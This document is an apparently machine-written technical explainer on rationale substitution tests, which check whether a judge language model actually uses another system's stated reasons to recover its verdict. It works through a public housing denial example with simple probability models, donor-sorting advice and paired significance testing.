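# Rationale substitution tests: does a judge model read the reasons it is given?

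## Recovering a verdict from its stated reasons, and why success is ambiguous

A rationale substitution test checks whether a language model that is given another system's reasons uses them. An AI system decides a case (the verdict) and writes down its reasons (the rationale). A second model, called the judge, or in some studies a simulator or predictor, reads the case and the rationale but not the verdict, and has to name the verdict. Judges often do this well. The test then replaces the rationale with a different text, such as reasons written for another case. If the judge still names the original verdict, its success did not depend on the original rationale.

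In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studies the explanations people get when a rule system refuses them. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its income is low enough and nothing in its history disqualifies it, but its net assets exceed $100,000 and it owns a home it could live in. Under the rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, either fact alone bars admission, so the verdict is "not allowed". Ordinary code applied the rules, and a language model, Gemma-4-12B, wrote the explanation for an audit log. The explanation began, "The application was denied because the net family assets exceed the permitted limit." It then cited the regulation and added that no other merit of the application could change the outcome.

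Suppose one AI system both made the ruling and explained it. A judge receives the rules, the family's details and the explanation, and has to say whether the family got in.

Any competent judge will answer "not allowed". The hard part is knowing how it got there.

### Why anyone runs the check

Testing whether a verdict can be recovered from its stated reasons is useful for auditing. An official who reviews thousands of housing decisions cannot follow the computation inside the AI system but can read its reasons. Those reasons only help if a careful reader can tell from them whether the family was accepted, so recovery is a sensible minimum requirement.

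Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *READER*. READER is a small language model that labels a passage as human-written or AI-written and gives a short justification, so that people who must act on the label, in schools for example, can inspect the evidence. The researchers turned each justification into numbers with BERT, an older language model, and trained a simple classifier to predict READER's verdict from the justification alone. The classifier was right 99.97% of the time, and 99.82% of the time with the words "AI" and "human" deleted. Su and colleagues conclude that the rationales are not merely decorative.

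Behind such checks stands an older idea, simulatability. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, who take it from a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, call a model simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. A good explanation should make the observer better at predicting. "Better" needs a baseline, and the usual measure supplies one:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

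A judge's recovery rate is the share of cases in which it names the original verdict. If a judge correctly names 70 of 100 housing verdicts from the case files alone and 90 when it also has the rationales, its recovery rate is 90%, a gain of 20 percentage points over the case files alone.

Simulatability studies give the observer different tasks, though. In *ConSim* (2025), the observer first sees examples of a model's predictions with explanations, then predicts the model's output on new cases without explanations, because explanations of those cases would leak the answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the observer a model's answer and explanation for one case and ask what the same model will answer on a slightly different one. Across 18 models, the explanations raised accuracy on that task by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

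The housing family shows that whether an explanation is sufficient depends on what the judge is asked. The explanation mentions only the family's assets. If the question is whether the system would admit the same family once its assets had fallen below the limit, a judge that relies on the explanation answers "allowed", which is wrong because the home still bars admission. Yet the same explanation is enough to recover the original verdict. Recovery is therefore the easier test, and a rationale can pass it while leaving out half of what decided the case.

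A rationale can also pass when the verdict is wrong, so an auditor who recovers the verdict still has to check it. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models compared pairs of answers and gave reasons for their preferences. Human annotators then read a sample of those reasons without seeing the question or the answers, and named the preference each one expressed. When a model had disagreed with the benchmark's human label, the annotators recovered the model's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from 2%.

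### Three routes to the same answer

The judge that said "not allowed" may have read the reasons. The explanation states that the assets exceed the limit, and the rules bar admission in that case, so the refusal follows. An auditor hopes the judge reached its verdict this way.

The judge model may instead have recovered the verdict from the word "denied". This is label leakage, in which the rationale reveals the verdict by naming it or through its typical form, regardless of the reasons given. Leakage through form is harder to spot. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had people explain the labels on pairs of sentences. People had labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An explanation of the form "there cannot be this if there is that" indicates a contradiction even without the original sentences. Camburu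 and colleagues also trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) pointed out that such a network only has to recognise the kind of explanation it is given.

Explanations usually leak the answer. Hase and colleagues estimated that a model could name the answer from the human-written explanation alone about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, and about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a collection of explained answers to common-sense questions. These figures include explanations whose reasons do settle the answer, and the researchers do not regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. But leakage weakens the evidence when an experimenter wants to know what a judge did with the reasons.

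READER's near-perfect result is good evidence that its rationales and verdicts agree with each other, but no evidence that anything checked the reasons against the text. Every rationale that Su and colleagues examined stated its own label, and deleting the label words still leaves stock complaints, such as "polished" and "generic" for AI-written text. In one example, READER correctly labelled a cat-food review as AI-written, but its rationale said partly that the review praised taste while stressing convenience, and the review mentions neither. A reader could still easily name the verdict from that rationale, and the classifier could not have caught the error because it never saw the passages being judged.

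The last route bypasses the rationale altogether. The family's file lists its assets and its home, the rules are there too, and a judge can work out the refusal for itself. Whatever lets the judge guess the verdict without the rationale is its prior: the facts of the case, the names of the labels, general knowledge, or memory of the data. The prior can be very strong. Arunkumar V enumerated all 2,304 combinations of facts that the benchmark's version of the housing rules distinguishes, and 2,292 of them end in refusal. A judge that answered "not allowed" without reading a word would be right on 99.5% of them. (Real applicants are not spread evenly over the combinations, so this is a fact about the benchmark and not about housing offices.)

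The score does not show which route the judge took. In a hypothetical set of 100 applications, half are successful, and each has a sound rationale that also states its verdict. Three judges can each use only one route, and a judge with no usable information tosses a coin.

| What the judge does | Correct with the rationale | Correct without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the stated reason to the rules | 100 | about 50 | about 50 |
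| Looks for "denied" or "approved" | 100 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Works the case out from the facts and ignores the rationale | 100 | 100 | 0 |

All three judges have a perfect recovery rate. Simulatability gain separates the judge that works from the facts from the other two, but it cannot separate the reader from the word-spotter. It even favours rationales that leak the verdict. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) starts from the principle that a measure of this type should give its highest score to a "rationale" that contains only the predicted label. By that standard, the ideal explanation for the housing family is the single word "denied". Hase and colleagues devised a correction for this, but any correction first needs a way to recognise leakage.

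*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) raises a more general version of the problem for models that write explanations. One concern is that a model could be given a decision and compose plausible reasons for it afterwards. The paper argues that if a model doing only this could pass the same evaluation, the evaluation has not isolated explanation. The same argument applies to judges. If a word-spotter and a rule-calculator both pass a recovery check, passing it does not show that a judge read the reasons.

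### What removing the rationale leaves open

The obvious remedy is to delete the rationale and run the judge again. This is worth doing every time, because it shows how well the judge does on its prior alone. If it recovers 95% of the verdicts from bare case files, a 96% recovery rate with rationales is only a one-point improvement.

But a run without reasons cannot show what the judge does when reasons are present. Suppose a judge reads the rationale when it has one and otherwise falls back on the rules. If it scores 100 both times, the gain is zero, even though it read the reasons whenever it had them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that models can often predict another model's outputs from little more than the class names, but they caution that small gains do not establish that the explanations went unused.

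A large drop after the reasons are removed can also be misleading. Kumar and Talukdar built a system for the sentence-pair task in which generators write an explanation arguing for each possible label, and another network uses the explanations and the sentences to pick a label. In one version, erasing the explanations cut accuracy from 91.6% to 33.8%, which is about chance with three labels. But accuracy was still 88.1% when they replaced each explanation with a random one that argued for the same label but came from a different pair of sentences. The network needed explanations to work, but made little use of what they said about the particular sentences. Kumar and Talukdar think it presumably used the form of each explanation to see which label was being considered, and then worked from the sentences. Their network was picking the correct label rather than recovering another system's verdict,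 but removing a judge's reasons can exaggerate its reliance on their content in the same way.

Deleting the rationale also changes the prompt in other ways. The prompt gets shorter, its layout changes, and it may still contain an instruction to consider an explanation that is no longer there. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured part of this effect. They asked 14 models whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct, sometimes with no explanation and sometimes with vacuous text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question. Adding the vacuous text made the models slightly more likely to reject answers. The shift was small, and these models were rating an answer rather than recovering a verdict. Still, a prompt with no explanation is not a neutral baseline, because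 some of any difference between runs with and without a rationale may come from the mere presence of a paragraph.

### Putting another text in its place

Substitution keeps a text where the rationale stood and changes what it says. The layout of the prompt stays the same, the length can stay close, and the judge still has something to read. If its answers now change, the content or wording of the text was doing some work. If they do not, the judge did not need what the original rationale said. Three kinds of substitute recur in the literature:

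- A re-paired rationale comes intact from another case, the donor case, as when the housing family's file carries an explanation that refused a different family because its income was too high.
- A scrambled rationale keeps the original's own material but puts its words, sentences or steps in another order, so that "denied", "assets" and "limit" are all still there and the argument is not.
- An opposite rationale concerns the same case and argues for the other verdict, here that the family qualifies after all.

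An opposite rationale lets the tester measure the follow rate as well as recovery. The follow rate is the share of cases in which the judge names the verdict that the substitute supports. The housing family also shows a difficulty with this design. The rules clearly rule out admitting the family, so any argument for admission has to misstate a fact or a rule, and a judge that rejects the argument may simply have noticed the error.

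The word "shuffled" is confusing here because it can mean two different operations. Kumar and Talukdar's "shuffled" explanations are re-paired, so each one is a fluent, intact text that belongs to another example. Cai and colleagues use the word in the same way for a reasoning trace borrowed from another question in the same field. Shuffling can also mean reordering the contents of a single text. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) reports a test that randomly reordered the sentences and words of short stories but left the questions about them unchanged. The models still did reasonably well on most tasks, except those on metaphor. Those texts were stories, not rationales, but the results show how much a model can get from vocabulary without word order.

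For the housing family, the re-paired text is a well-made argument about a different family, while the scrambled text is about the right family but no longer forms an argument. A judge that checks the reasons against the file should have trouble with the re-paired text. A judge that only picks out words like "denied" could recover the verdict from both, provided the donor family was also refused. A claim that the judge withstood shuffling therefore means little unless the reader knows what the experimenter shuffled.

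## What each substitution shows and how to score it

A full substitution test gives the judge six versions of every case, which differ only in the text in the rationale's place. The verdict to recover is always the one the AI system originally gave.

The table shows how three idealised judges would answer. The first checks the reasons against the case and relies on them only if they hold up. The second notices only which verdict the reasons favour. The third ignores the reasons and answers from its prior.

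| Text in the rationale's place | Judge that checks the reasons | Judge that reads only direction | Judge that uses only its prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rationale | Original verdict | Original verdict | Prior's guess |
| None | Prior's guess | Prior's guess | Prior's guess |
| Re-paired, donor had the same verdict | Sets the text aside, then prior's guess | Original verdict | Prior's guess |
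| Re-paired, donor had the other verdict | Sets the text aside, then prior's guess | Other verdict | Prior's guess |
| Scrambled | Original verdict if it can rebuild the argument, otherwise prior's guess | Original verdict if the telling words survive | Prior's guess |
| Opposite | Other verdict, unless it finds a flaw | Other verdict | Prior's guess |

### What to expect from each version

The run with the true rationale is the baseline for the other comparisons, and the run without a rationale measures the judge's prior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same comparison by having human users and language models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. A language model can be given the same case in each run with no memory of the earlier runs, whereas a person remembers the first attempt.

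Suppose the housing family's file contains an explanation written for another family, which was refused because its income was too high. A direction-only judge still answers "not allowed". A judge that checks the reason will reject it because this family's income is low, but may then apply the rules, find the assets and also answer "not allowed". Same-verdict donors therefore separate these two judges only on cases where the prior is unreliable. A judge could also treat the false reason as evidence that the refusal was a mistake, and answer "allowed". If recovery with same-verdict donors drops below the no-rationale score, the judge is probably doing something like this.

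Direction-only judges are easier to distinguish from judges that check the reasons when the donor explanation comes from a case with the opposite verdict. For example, the explanation might be that a different family was allowed in because its savings were modest. A direction-only judge would move toward "allowed", but a judge that checks would find more than $100,000 in this family's file and discard the explanation.

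Scrambling is the hardest version to interpret. The word "denied" remains in the text, so a direction-only judge may score just as well. But a capable reader can often rebuild a short argument from "assets", "exceed" and "limit", so success on scrambled text does not prove that the judge ignored the argument. Reordering the sentences of the housing explanation leaves its one real reason intact, while reordering the words breaks up the sentence that gives it. If the score falls, the judge may have missed the argument or may only have had trouble with the garbled text.

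An opposite rationale concerns the right family, so a judge can't reject it as a poor fit. If its argument is plausible, the direction-only judge and the judge that checks will both follow it, and only the prior-only judge will ignore it. The opposite rationale is therefore a good test of whether the text influences the judge at all, but it does little to distinguish a judge that checks the argument from one that follows only its direction.

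*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a related reversal test on a model that grades answers to health questions. For each of 500 conversations, the researchers took one grading criterion and had a language model write one answer meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it. The grader's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly written answers may explain some of the failures. Still, the correct grade was meant to differ between the two answers, whereas an opposite rationale leaves the case unchanged, so a judge that keeps its original verdict may be right. A low reversal rate is therefore stronger evidence of a fault in this grader than in a judge given a substituted rationale.

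### A simple model

The following model is an illustration and makes no claim about how language models work inside. Suppose the rationale settles the judge's answer with probability r. Otherwise the judge falls back on its prior, which recovers the original verdict with probability p. Then:

- recovery with the true rationale = r + (1 − r)p
- recovery with no rationale = p
- recovery with an opposite rationale = (1 − r)p

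With the true rationale, the judge recovers the original verdict if the rationale decides the case or if the judge's prior is right. With an opposite rationale, it recovers that verdict only if the rationale doesn't decide the case and the prior is right. The true score minus the opposite score is therefore r, the share of cases that the rationale decides. Dividing the opposite score by 1 − r gives p, the share of the remaining cases in which the prior is right.

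That calculation doesn't use the no-rationale run, so the run can serve as a check. If the model is roughly right, the score without a rationale should be close to the calculated p.

Psychologists have long used the same algebra to separate two influences on memory. People may recognise a word because they recollect seeing it or because it merely feels familiar. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces the method to Larry Jacoby's 1991 "process dissociation procedure", which compares a condition in which both influences favour the same response with one in which they conflict. *Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment* describes a version in which people study words in red or green and must then call "old" only the words from one colour. A word from the other colour still feels familiar, and only recollecting its colour prevents a wrong answer. The estimates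 use the formulas for r and p with other letters, R = included − excluded and F = excluded / (1 − R), where "included" is the rate at which people answer "old" to words from the chosen colour and "excluded" is the rate for the other colour.

The Stroop task is an even closer parallel. People name the ink colour of a printed colour word, such as "red" printed in blue. The word may agree or conflict with the ink, much as a rationale may agree or conflict with a judge's prior. Balota reports that Lindsay and Jacoby used the method to estimate the influences of the word and the colour separately. In one of their experiments, the word's influence was 0.56 when the word and ink agreed on most trials and 0.30 when they conflicted on most, while the colour's influence barely changed. People evidently learned to discount a misleading source. A judge that receives many cases in one prompt might also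 learn to discount rationales, which would make r depend on the proportion of false rationales in the prompt. Giving the judge each case in a separate prompt removes that risk.

### Two judges with the same recovery rate

In a hypothetical set of 200 cases, half have the verdict "allowed" and half "not allowed". Judge A and Judge B each recover 180 verdicts when given the true rationales. When given opposite rationales, A recovers 168 and B recovers 44.

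For Judge A, r = 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 and p = 0.84 / 0.94 = 0.89. For Judge B, r = 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68 and p = 0.22 / 0.32 = 0.69. The text therefore determines the outcome in about one case in seventeen for A and two in three for B. An auditor who saw only the 90% recovery rates would miss this difference.

The rest of the table follows from these estimates. The model does not specify how a judge treats reasons from another case, so each kind of donor has two rows, one for a judge that reads only their direction and one for one that dismisses reasons that do not fit.

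| Condition | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True rationale (observed) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opposite rationale (observed) | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| No rationale | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Same-verdict donor, reads only direction | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same-verdict donor, dismisses poor fit | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Other-verdict donor, reads only direction | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Other-verdict donor, dismisses poor fit | 0.89 | 0.69 |
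| Random donor, reads only direction | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Random donor, dismisses poor fit | 0.89 | 0.69 |

For Judge B, the same-verdict donor is the decisive experiment. A score near 0.90 would mean that any refusal works as well as the right one, so B uses the rationale only to identify the verdict. A score near 0.69 would mean that B's judgments depend on whether the reasons belong to the case. For Judge A, the two predictions differ by about one point, which is too little for any practical experiment to detect. The distinction matters little for A because it hardly uses the text.

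The table has no row for scrambled rationales because the model gives no prediction for them. A prediction would require knowing how much of the argument a judge can rebuild from the scrambled text.

When there are two verdicts and the judge always picks one, the follow rate is 100% minus the recovery rate, which gives 16% for A and 78% for B. A's 16% does not measure how often the opposite rationale persuaded it, because A already named the wrong verdict in 10% of cases when it had the true rationale. Only the six-point increase is evidence of influence, and it equals r.

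### Why donors must be sorted by verdict

The easiest way to re-pair rationales is to shuffle them among the cases at random. In a balanced set, about half the donor cases then have the same verdict as the case that receives their rationale. For a direction-only Judge B, the random-donor score of 0.56 is the average of the scores for same-verdict and opposite-verdict donors. Those two scores, 0.90 and 0.22, are the informative ones, but they don't appear in the results.

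The average can also mislead about which judge reads more carefully. From a starting level of 0.90, a direction-only B falls by 34 points under random donors, while a version of B that dismisses reasons that don't fit falls by only 21. Treating the larger fall as a sign of closer reading would rank the two in the wrong order.

Unbalanced verdicts make matters worse. Nearly all combinations of facts in the housing benchmark end in refusal, so two drawn at random share a verdict about 99% of the time, and random re-pairing is almost entirely a same-verdict experiment. Because the tester knows every verdict, they can fix this by drawing donors separately from the same-verdict and different-verdict groups and reporting a score for each. Kumar and Talukdar did part of this by taking all their donors from the same label.

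The donor's subject also matters. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) studied explanations in prompts that teach a model a task by example, and found that random swaps within a dataset had mixed effects, while explanations from a different dataset consistently lowered accuracy. Those models were solving tasks rather than recovering verdicts, but a judge could also react to a change of subject. A donor about car insurance in a housing file therefore tests the effect of that change as well as whether the reasons fit the family.

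A judge that responds perfectly to other-verdict donors may still not have read the reasons. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained models so that a small classifier could predict a checkable claim from the model's internal representation of its rationale. In a synthetic task, the classifier followed swapped rationales every time, compared with 6.25% of the time without this training. But when they applied the method to explanations of computer code, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time even though the explanations described unrelated algorithms. They note that a model may pass a swap test by exploiting templates. Similarly, a judge that relies on recognising the stock opening of a refusal will follow every other-verdict donor and every opposite rationale in a substitution test. Same-verdict donors reveal this problem, because the judge's score does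 not fall when a donor's reasons replace the original ones.

### Where the simple model fails

The model's weakest assumption is that an opposite rationale determines the judge's answer as often as a true one does. An opposite rationale usually has to misstate something, as with the housing family, and when a good judge resists it for that reason, r comes out too low.

Suppose Judge B would have followed an opposite rationale in 68% of cases but finds the flaw in half of these and goes back to its prior. Its recovery rate with opposite rationales rises from 0.22 to about 0.45, and the estimate of r falls from 0.68 to 0.45, even though B is reading more carefully than before. A judge that read every word and caught every error could have an r close to zero, the same as a judge that never read the rationale.

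The no-rationale check helps here. In the example, the formula now gives p = 0.82, while B's score without a rationale is still 0.69. A gap in this direction suggests that the simple mixture doesn't fully explain the scores. It doesn't identify the cause, because the recovery rate can be the same whether the judge overruled the text or didn't read it.

A similar gap appears when the two routes are not independent. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether to assume independence. Balota reports that Curran and Hintzman found correlated estimates of recollection and familiarity, and that Jacoby and Shrout replied that such correlations arise from averaging over items or people. Dependence seems likely in a language model, because a judge may use the rationale in hard cases but not in obvious ones.

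A test set might contain 100 easy cases, where the prior is always right and the judge never uses the rationale, and 100 hard ones, where the prior is right half the time and the rationale determines the verdict in 80% of cases. The judge recovers 190 of the 200 verdicts with true rationales, 110 with opposite ones and 150 with none. The difference between the true and opposite scores gives r = 0.40, the correct average over all cases. But the formula gives p = 0.92, while the no-rationale score is 0.75.

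Another estimate of r comes from a measure that Mayne and colleagues call normalised simulatability gain:

simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. In their experiments it ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Under the simple model it equals r. It does not use opposite rationales, so the judge's resistance to bad arguments cannot distort it.

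In the easy-and-hard example, however, the normalised gain is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, while the true-minus-opposite difference is 0.40. Both are right, because the text determines the verdict in 40% of all cases and in 80% of the cases the judge would otherwise get wrong. When the two estimates disagree, the judge's use of the rationale varies from case to case, or the judge treats true and opposite rationales differently.

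Mayne and colleagues point out that the normalised gain becomes erratic when the prior is strong, because the divisor is small. The model predicts that Judge A will recover about 179 verdicts with no rationale. The normalised gain is 0.13 if the run produces 177 and −0.05 if it produces 181. Judge B has more room to improve, so the same four-case swing moves its estimate by only about 0.02. For a judge like A, the opposite rationale gives a steadier measurement.

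### Comparing answers case by case

Judge A's recovery fell by 12 cases, from 180 to 168. To tell whether the drop could be chance, we need to know which cases changed. Suppose A was right with both rationales on 166 cases, right only with the true rationale on 14, right only with the opposite one on 2, and wrong with both on 18.

The usual tool is McNemar's exact test, which uses only the cases where the two outcomes differ. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, explains that if neither side has an advantage, each changed case is equally likely to go either way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes 8 that the old one got wrong, breaks 1 that the old one got right, and makes no difference to the other 11. Accuracy rises by 7/20, or 0.35,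 but the test uses only the 8 fixes and the 1 break.

Judge A has 16 changed cases, split 14 to 2. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that lopsided about 0.4% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.004. (This p-value is unrelated to p, the strength of the prior.) The result is strong evidence that the opposite rationales had some effect on A, but not that the effect is large. Judge B would pass the same test, though its r is eleven times A's.

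The p-value depends on the number of changed cases as well as how they split between the two directions. If the same fall of 12 had come from 32 cases changing one way and 20 the other, the p-value would have been about 0.13.

Reports should therefore give the size of the difference with a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the margin from the difference on each question rather than from the two totals. Some questions are easy in both conditions and some are hard in both, and pairing removes that shared variation. For Judge A, the paired calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 200 would give an interval of about −1 to 13, which includes zero. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, reports an interval alongside McNemar's test, using the exact version of the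 test below 25 changed cases and an approximation above that.

Small experiments may be unable to detect an effect. Even if five changed cases all go the same way, the p-value is 0.0625, so a test needs at least six to reach the customary 0.05. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two commercial models and found a gap of 14.3 percentage points in one condition, with a p-value of 0.39. A substitution test with a result like that would not show that the judge ignores its rationales, because the confidence interval would include sizeable effects as well as none.

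Some verdicts change merely because the prompt changed. One way to measure how often this happens is to reword the true rationale without altering its meaning and count the verdicts that change. Chan and colleagues applied the same principle to measures of explanation quality, which should change little when an edit preserves meaning and a lot when it doesn't. They used the label itself as a minimal rationale and edited that, but the comparison works just as well for full paragraphs. If rewording changes 15 of Judge A's verdicts, the 16 changes under opposite rationales are much weaker evidence that it reads the rationale, although their 14-to-2 split would still need explaining.

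### Several donors and repeated answers

With only one donor per case, a few odd texts can skew the results. It is better to give each case several donors of each kind, for example five with the same verdict and five with the other verdict.

However, 200 cases with five donors each do not give 1,000 independent observations, because the judge will probably recover the verdict in an easy case whichever donor is used. Miller shows a similar effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension test that asks many questions about the same passage. The correct margin of error there was about three times the one that ignored this grouping.

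The simplest solution is to average over the donors within each case and then compare the 200 averages. McNemar's test no longer applies, because a case can now score 0.6 instead of 0 or 1. *evalci* offers a substitute that randomly flips the sign of each case's difference many times and checks how often the resulting mean difference is as large as the observed one.

Language models also vary in their answers to the same prompt. Averaging several answers reduces this noise. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

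Pairing and averaging can make much smaller effects detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separated the two kinds of noise across many tests and models and found that, in paired comparisons, variation between repeated answers is usually the larger one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison without pairing or averaging needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. At these thresholds, Judge A's six-point effect would be missed without either method and detected with both.

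Miller advises against making the judge deterministic by setting its temperature (the amount of randomness in its word choice) to zero. A model with a 51% probability of answering "allowed" would then give that answer every time, and in one of Miller's examples the variation between questions triples. A deterministic judge can also hide the effect of a substitution. If an opposite rationale lowers the probability of the original verdict from 95% to 55%, the judge still gives the same answer, so the test doesn't detect the shift.

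When the judge answers in a single word without reasoning first, the tester can often read the probability of each verdict directly. This avoids the noise of repeated sampling and captures shifts too small to change the verdict. When the judge reasons before it answers, the practical alternative is to sample its answer repeatedly.

### More than two verdicts

Many systems have more than two possible verdicts. A housing office might admit a family, refuse it or refer the file to a caseworker. A judge model given an argument for admission could then switch from "refuse" to "refer" rather than to "admit".

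*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) offers a precedent for scoring this. The researchers changed the answers inside reference passages. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they edited the passage to say that the country had declared war on Taiwan. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, then counted how often it gave the original answer, the substitute, or something else. One model they trained rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It gave the original answer in at most about 20% of cases, and many of its remaining answers matched neither.

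Longpre and colleagues measured how much a model relies on memory rather than the text by dividing the number of original answers by the combined number of original and substitute answers. This ratio ignores all other answers. A judge that names the original verdict 20 times, the substitute's verdict 20 times and some other verdict 60 times scores 0.5, the same as a judge that names the original and the substitute's verdict 50 times each. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that the ratio cannot distinguish how a model behaves on different questions if the model never knew the original answers. A substitution test should report the recovery rate, the follow rate and the remainder, each as a share of all cases.

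These three numbers can be used to check the simple model. If the opposite rationale works by persuading the judge, the follow rate should rise by as much as recovery falls, and both changes should equal r. If recovery instead falls by 40 points and the follow rate rises by only 15, the other 25 points have gone to verdicts that neither text supported, and part of what looked like attention to the reasons was probably confusion.

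Having more possible verdicts also changes the scores with random donors. With three equally common verdicts, only about a third of random donors share the case's verdict, so a direction-only Judge B would drop to about 0.45 rather than 0.56. Two experiments with random donors are comparable only if they have the same mix of verdicts.

### Cases the prior gets wrong

Most cases in an average test set reveal little about whether a judge reads the rationale, because the judge could have recovered the verdict without it. Judge A fails about 21 of its 200 cases when it has no rationale, and under the model, true rationales correct only one or two of those failures. Judge B fails about 62, and true rationales correct about 42. Separately scoring the cases that each judge fails without a rationale shows the difference between the judges, even if no opposite rationales are tested.

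Cases where the AI system misapplied the rules are often the ones an auditor most needs. Suppose the system had wrongly admitted the housing family. A judge that applies the rules itself would answer "not allowed" and fail to recover the system's verdict. The rationale would be its only evidence that the system had decided otherwise.

Poché and colleagues applied this idea by choosing test cases so that the original model had got half of them wrong. An observer that always gave the correct answer should then score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, observers given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7. To reach 0.7, an observer must match at least 40% of the original model's errors, so different models evidently tend to make the same mistakes. Including more errors weakens the prior but doesn't remove it. The researchers still recommend including them because this spreads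 the scores out and makes them easier to interpret.

Chan and colleagues also score correct and incorrect predictions separately. For a substitution test, it is more direct to split cases by whether the judge recovers them without a rationale. Whether the AI system's verdict is correct only roughly predicts this.

Selecting difficult cases can make luck look like an effect of the rationales. If a judge guesses at random on 40 cases, it will get about 20 wrong in one run without rationales and about 10 of those 20 right in a second. An experimenter who selected the 20 failures and then added the true rationales would credit the rationales with those 10 recoveries. To avoid this, the tester can use one set of runs without rationales to choose the difficult cases and a fresh set to measure how well the judge does on them without help.

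## Writing substitute rationales that stay fluent and on topic

A badly written substitute can make it look as if a judge ignores rationales when it actually reads them. Suppose a tester replaces the housing family's explanation with a paragraph about the American Civil War. The judge reads the paragraph, finds it irrelevant to the application, and answers "not allowed" based on the file. Recovery has not fallen, so the tester wrongly concludes that the judge doesn't read rationales.

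Garbled text can cause the reverse mistake. If the judge treats the whole prompt as broken and guesses, its recovery rate falls, which looks like evidence that it relied on the original reasons.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted models partway through a problem, altered their written reasoning and let them continue. In some runs they replaced a step with a random Wikipedia paragraph, and in others they inserted random characters into a step until these made up a third of it. These changes suited their question of whether models recover from disruption, but a substitute rationale should change the reasons and as little else as possible.

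### The housing case written out

Suppose the family's file gives an income of $31,000 against a limit of $48,000, net assets of $130,000 against a limit of $100,000, a house the family could live in, and a clean history. (Of these figures, only the asset limit comes from the real rules.) A set of texts for this file might look like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The file lists net family assets of $130,000. The rules set a ceiling of $100,000 and exclude any household above it. The application therefore fails. |
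| Paraphrase | According to the file, the family's net assets come to $130,000. The rules bar any household with more than $100,000. The application therefore fails. |
| Re-paired, same verdict | The file lists annual income of $71,000. The rules set a ceiling of $48,000 and exclude any household above it. The application therefore fails. |
| Re-paired, other verdict | The file lists net family assets of $40,000. This is below the ceiling of $100,000, and the household meets every other condition. The application therefore succeeds. |
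| Opposite | The file lists annual income of $31,000. The rules set a ceiling of $48,000, and nothing in the family's history disqualifies it. The application therefore succeeds. |
| Scrambled sentences | The application therefore fails. The rules set a ceiling of $100,000 and exclude any household above it. The file lists net family assets of $130,000. |
| Scrambled words | above rules $130,000 the fails of any net ceiling application the and household $100,000 file a it lists therefore exclude assets the set family of |
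| Vacuous | The family in this file applied for public housing. The office considered its income, assets, home and history under the rules. The application therefore fails. |

Every version has between 24 and 26 words, and all but the scrambled ones end by stating a verdict in the same form.

### Choosing and adapting a donor

A re-paired rationale is the easiest substitute to make fluent, because some model already wrote it as a real explanation. The work lies in choosing the donor:

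1. Sort the possible donors by verdict.
2. Within each verdict, look for cases on the same topic, here other applications for public housing under the same rules.
3. Keep donors whose rationales came from the same model and prompt as the original and are about the same length.
4. Remove whatever merely shows that the text came from another file, such as names, dates and reference numbers.

A same-verdict donor must also cite a different condition from the original. Another refusal over excess assets would be the true rationale with the wrong figure in it. A refusal over home ownership would be worse because this family does own a home, so the swapped text would give a valid reason that the original left out, and a careful judge would be right to accept it. The income refusal in the table avoids both problems.

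In step 4, the donor's income of $71,000 has to stay, even though the family's file lists $31,000, because a careful judge should catch that mismatch. If the tester changed the figure to $31,000, the text would contain the false statement that $31,000 is above $48,000, and a judge could reject it without opening the file. The simplest way to handle names is to replace them all with "the family" in every rationale, including the originals, so that the editing does not reveal which rationales are donors.

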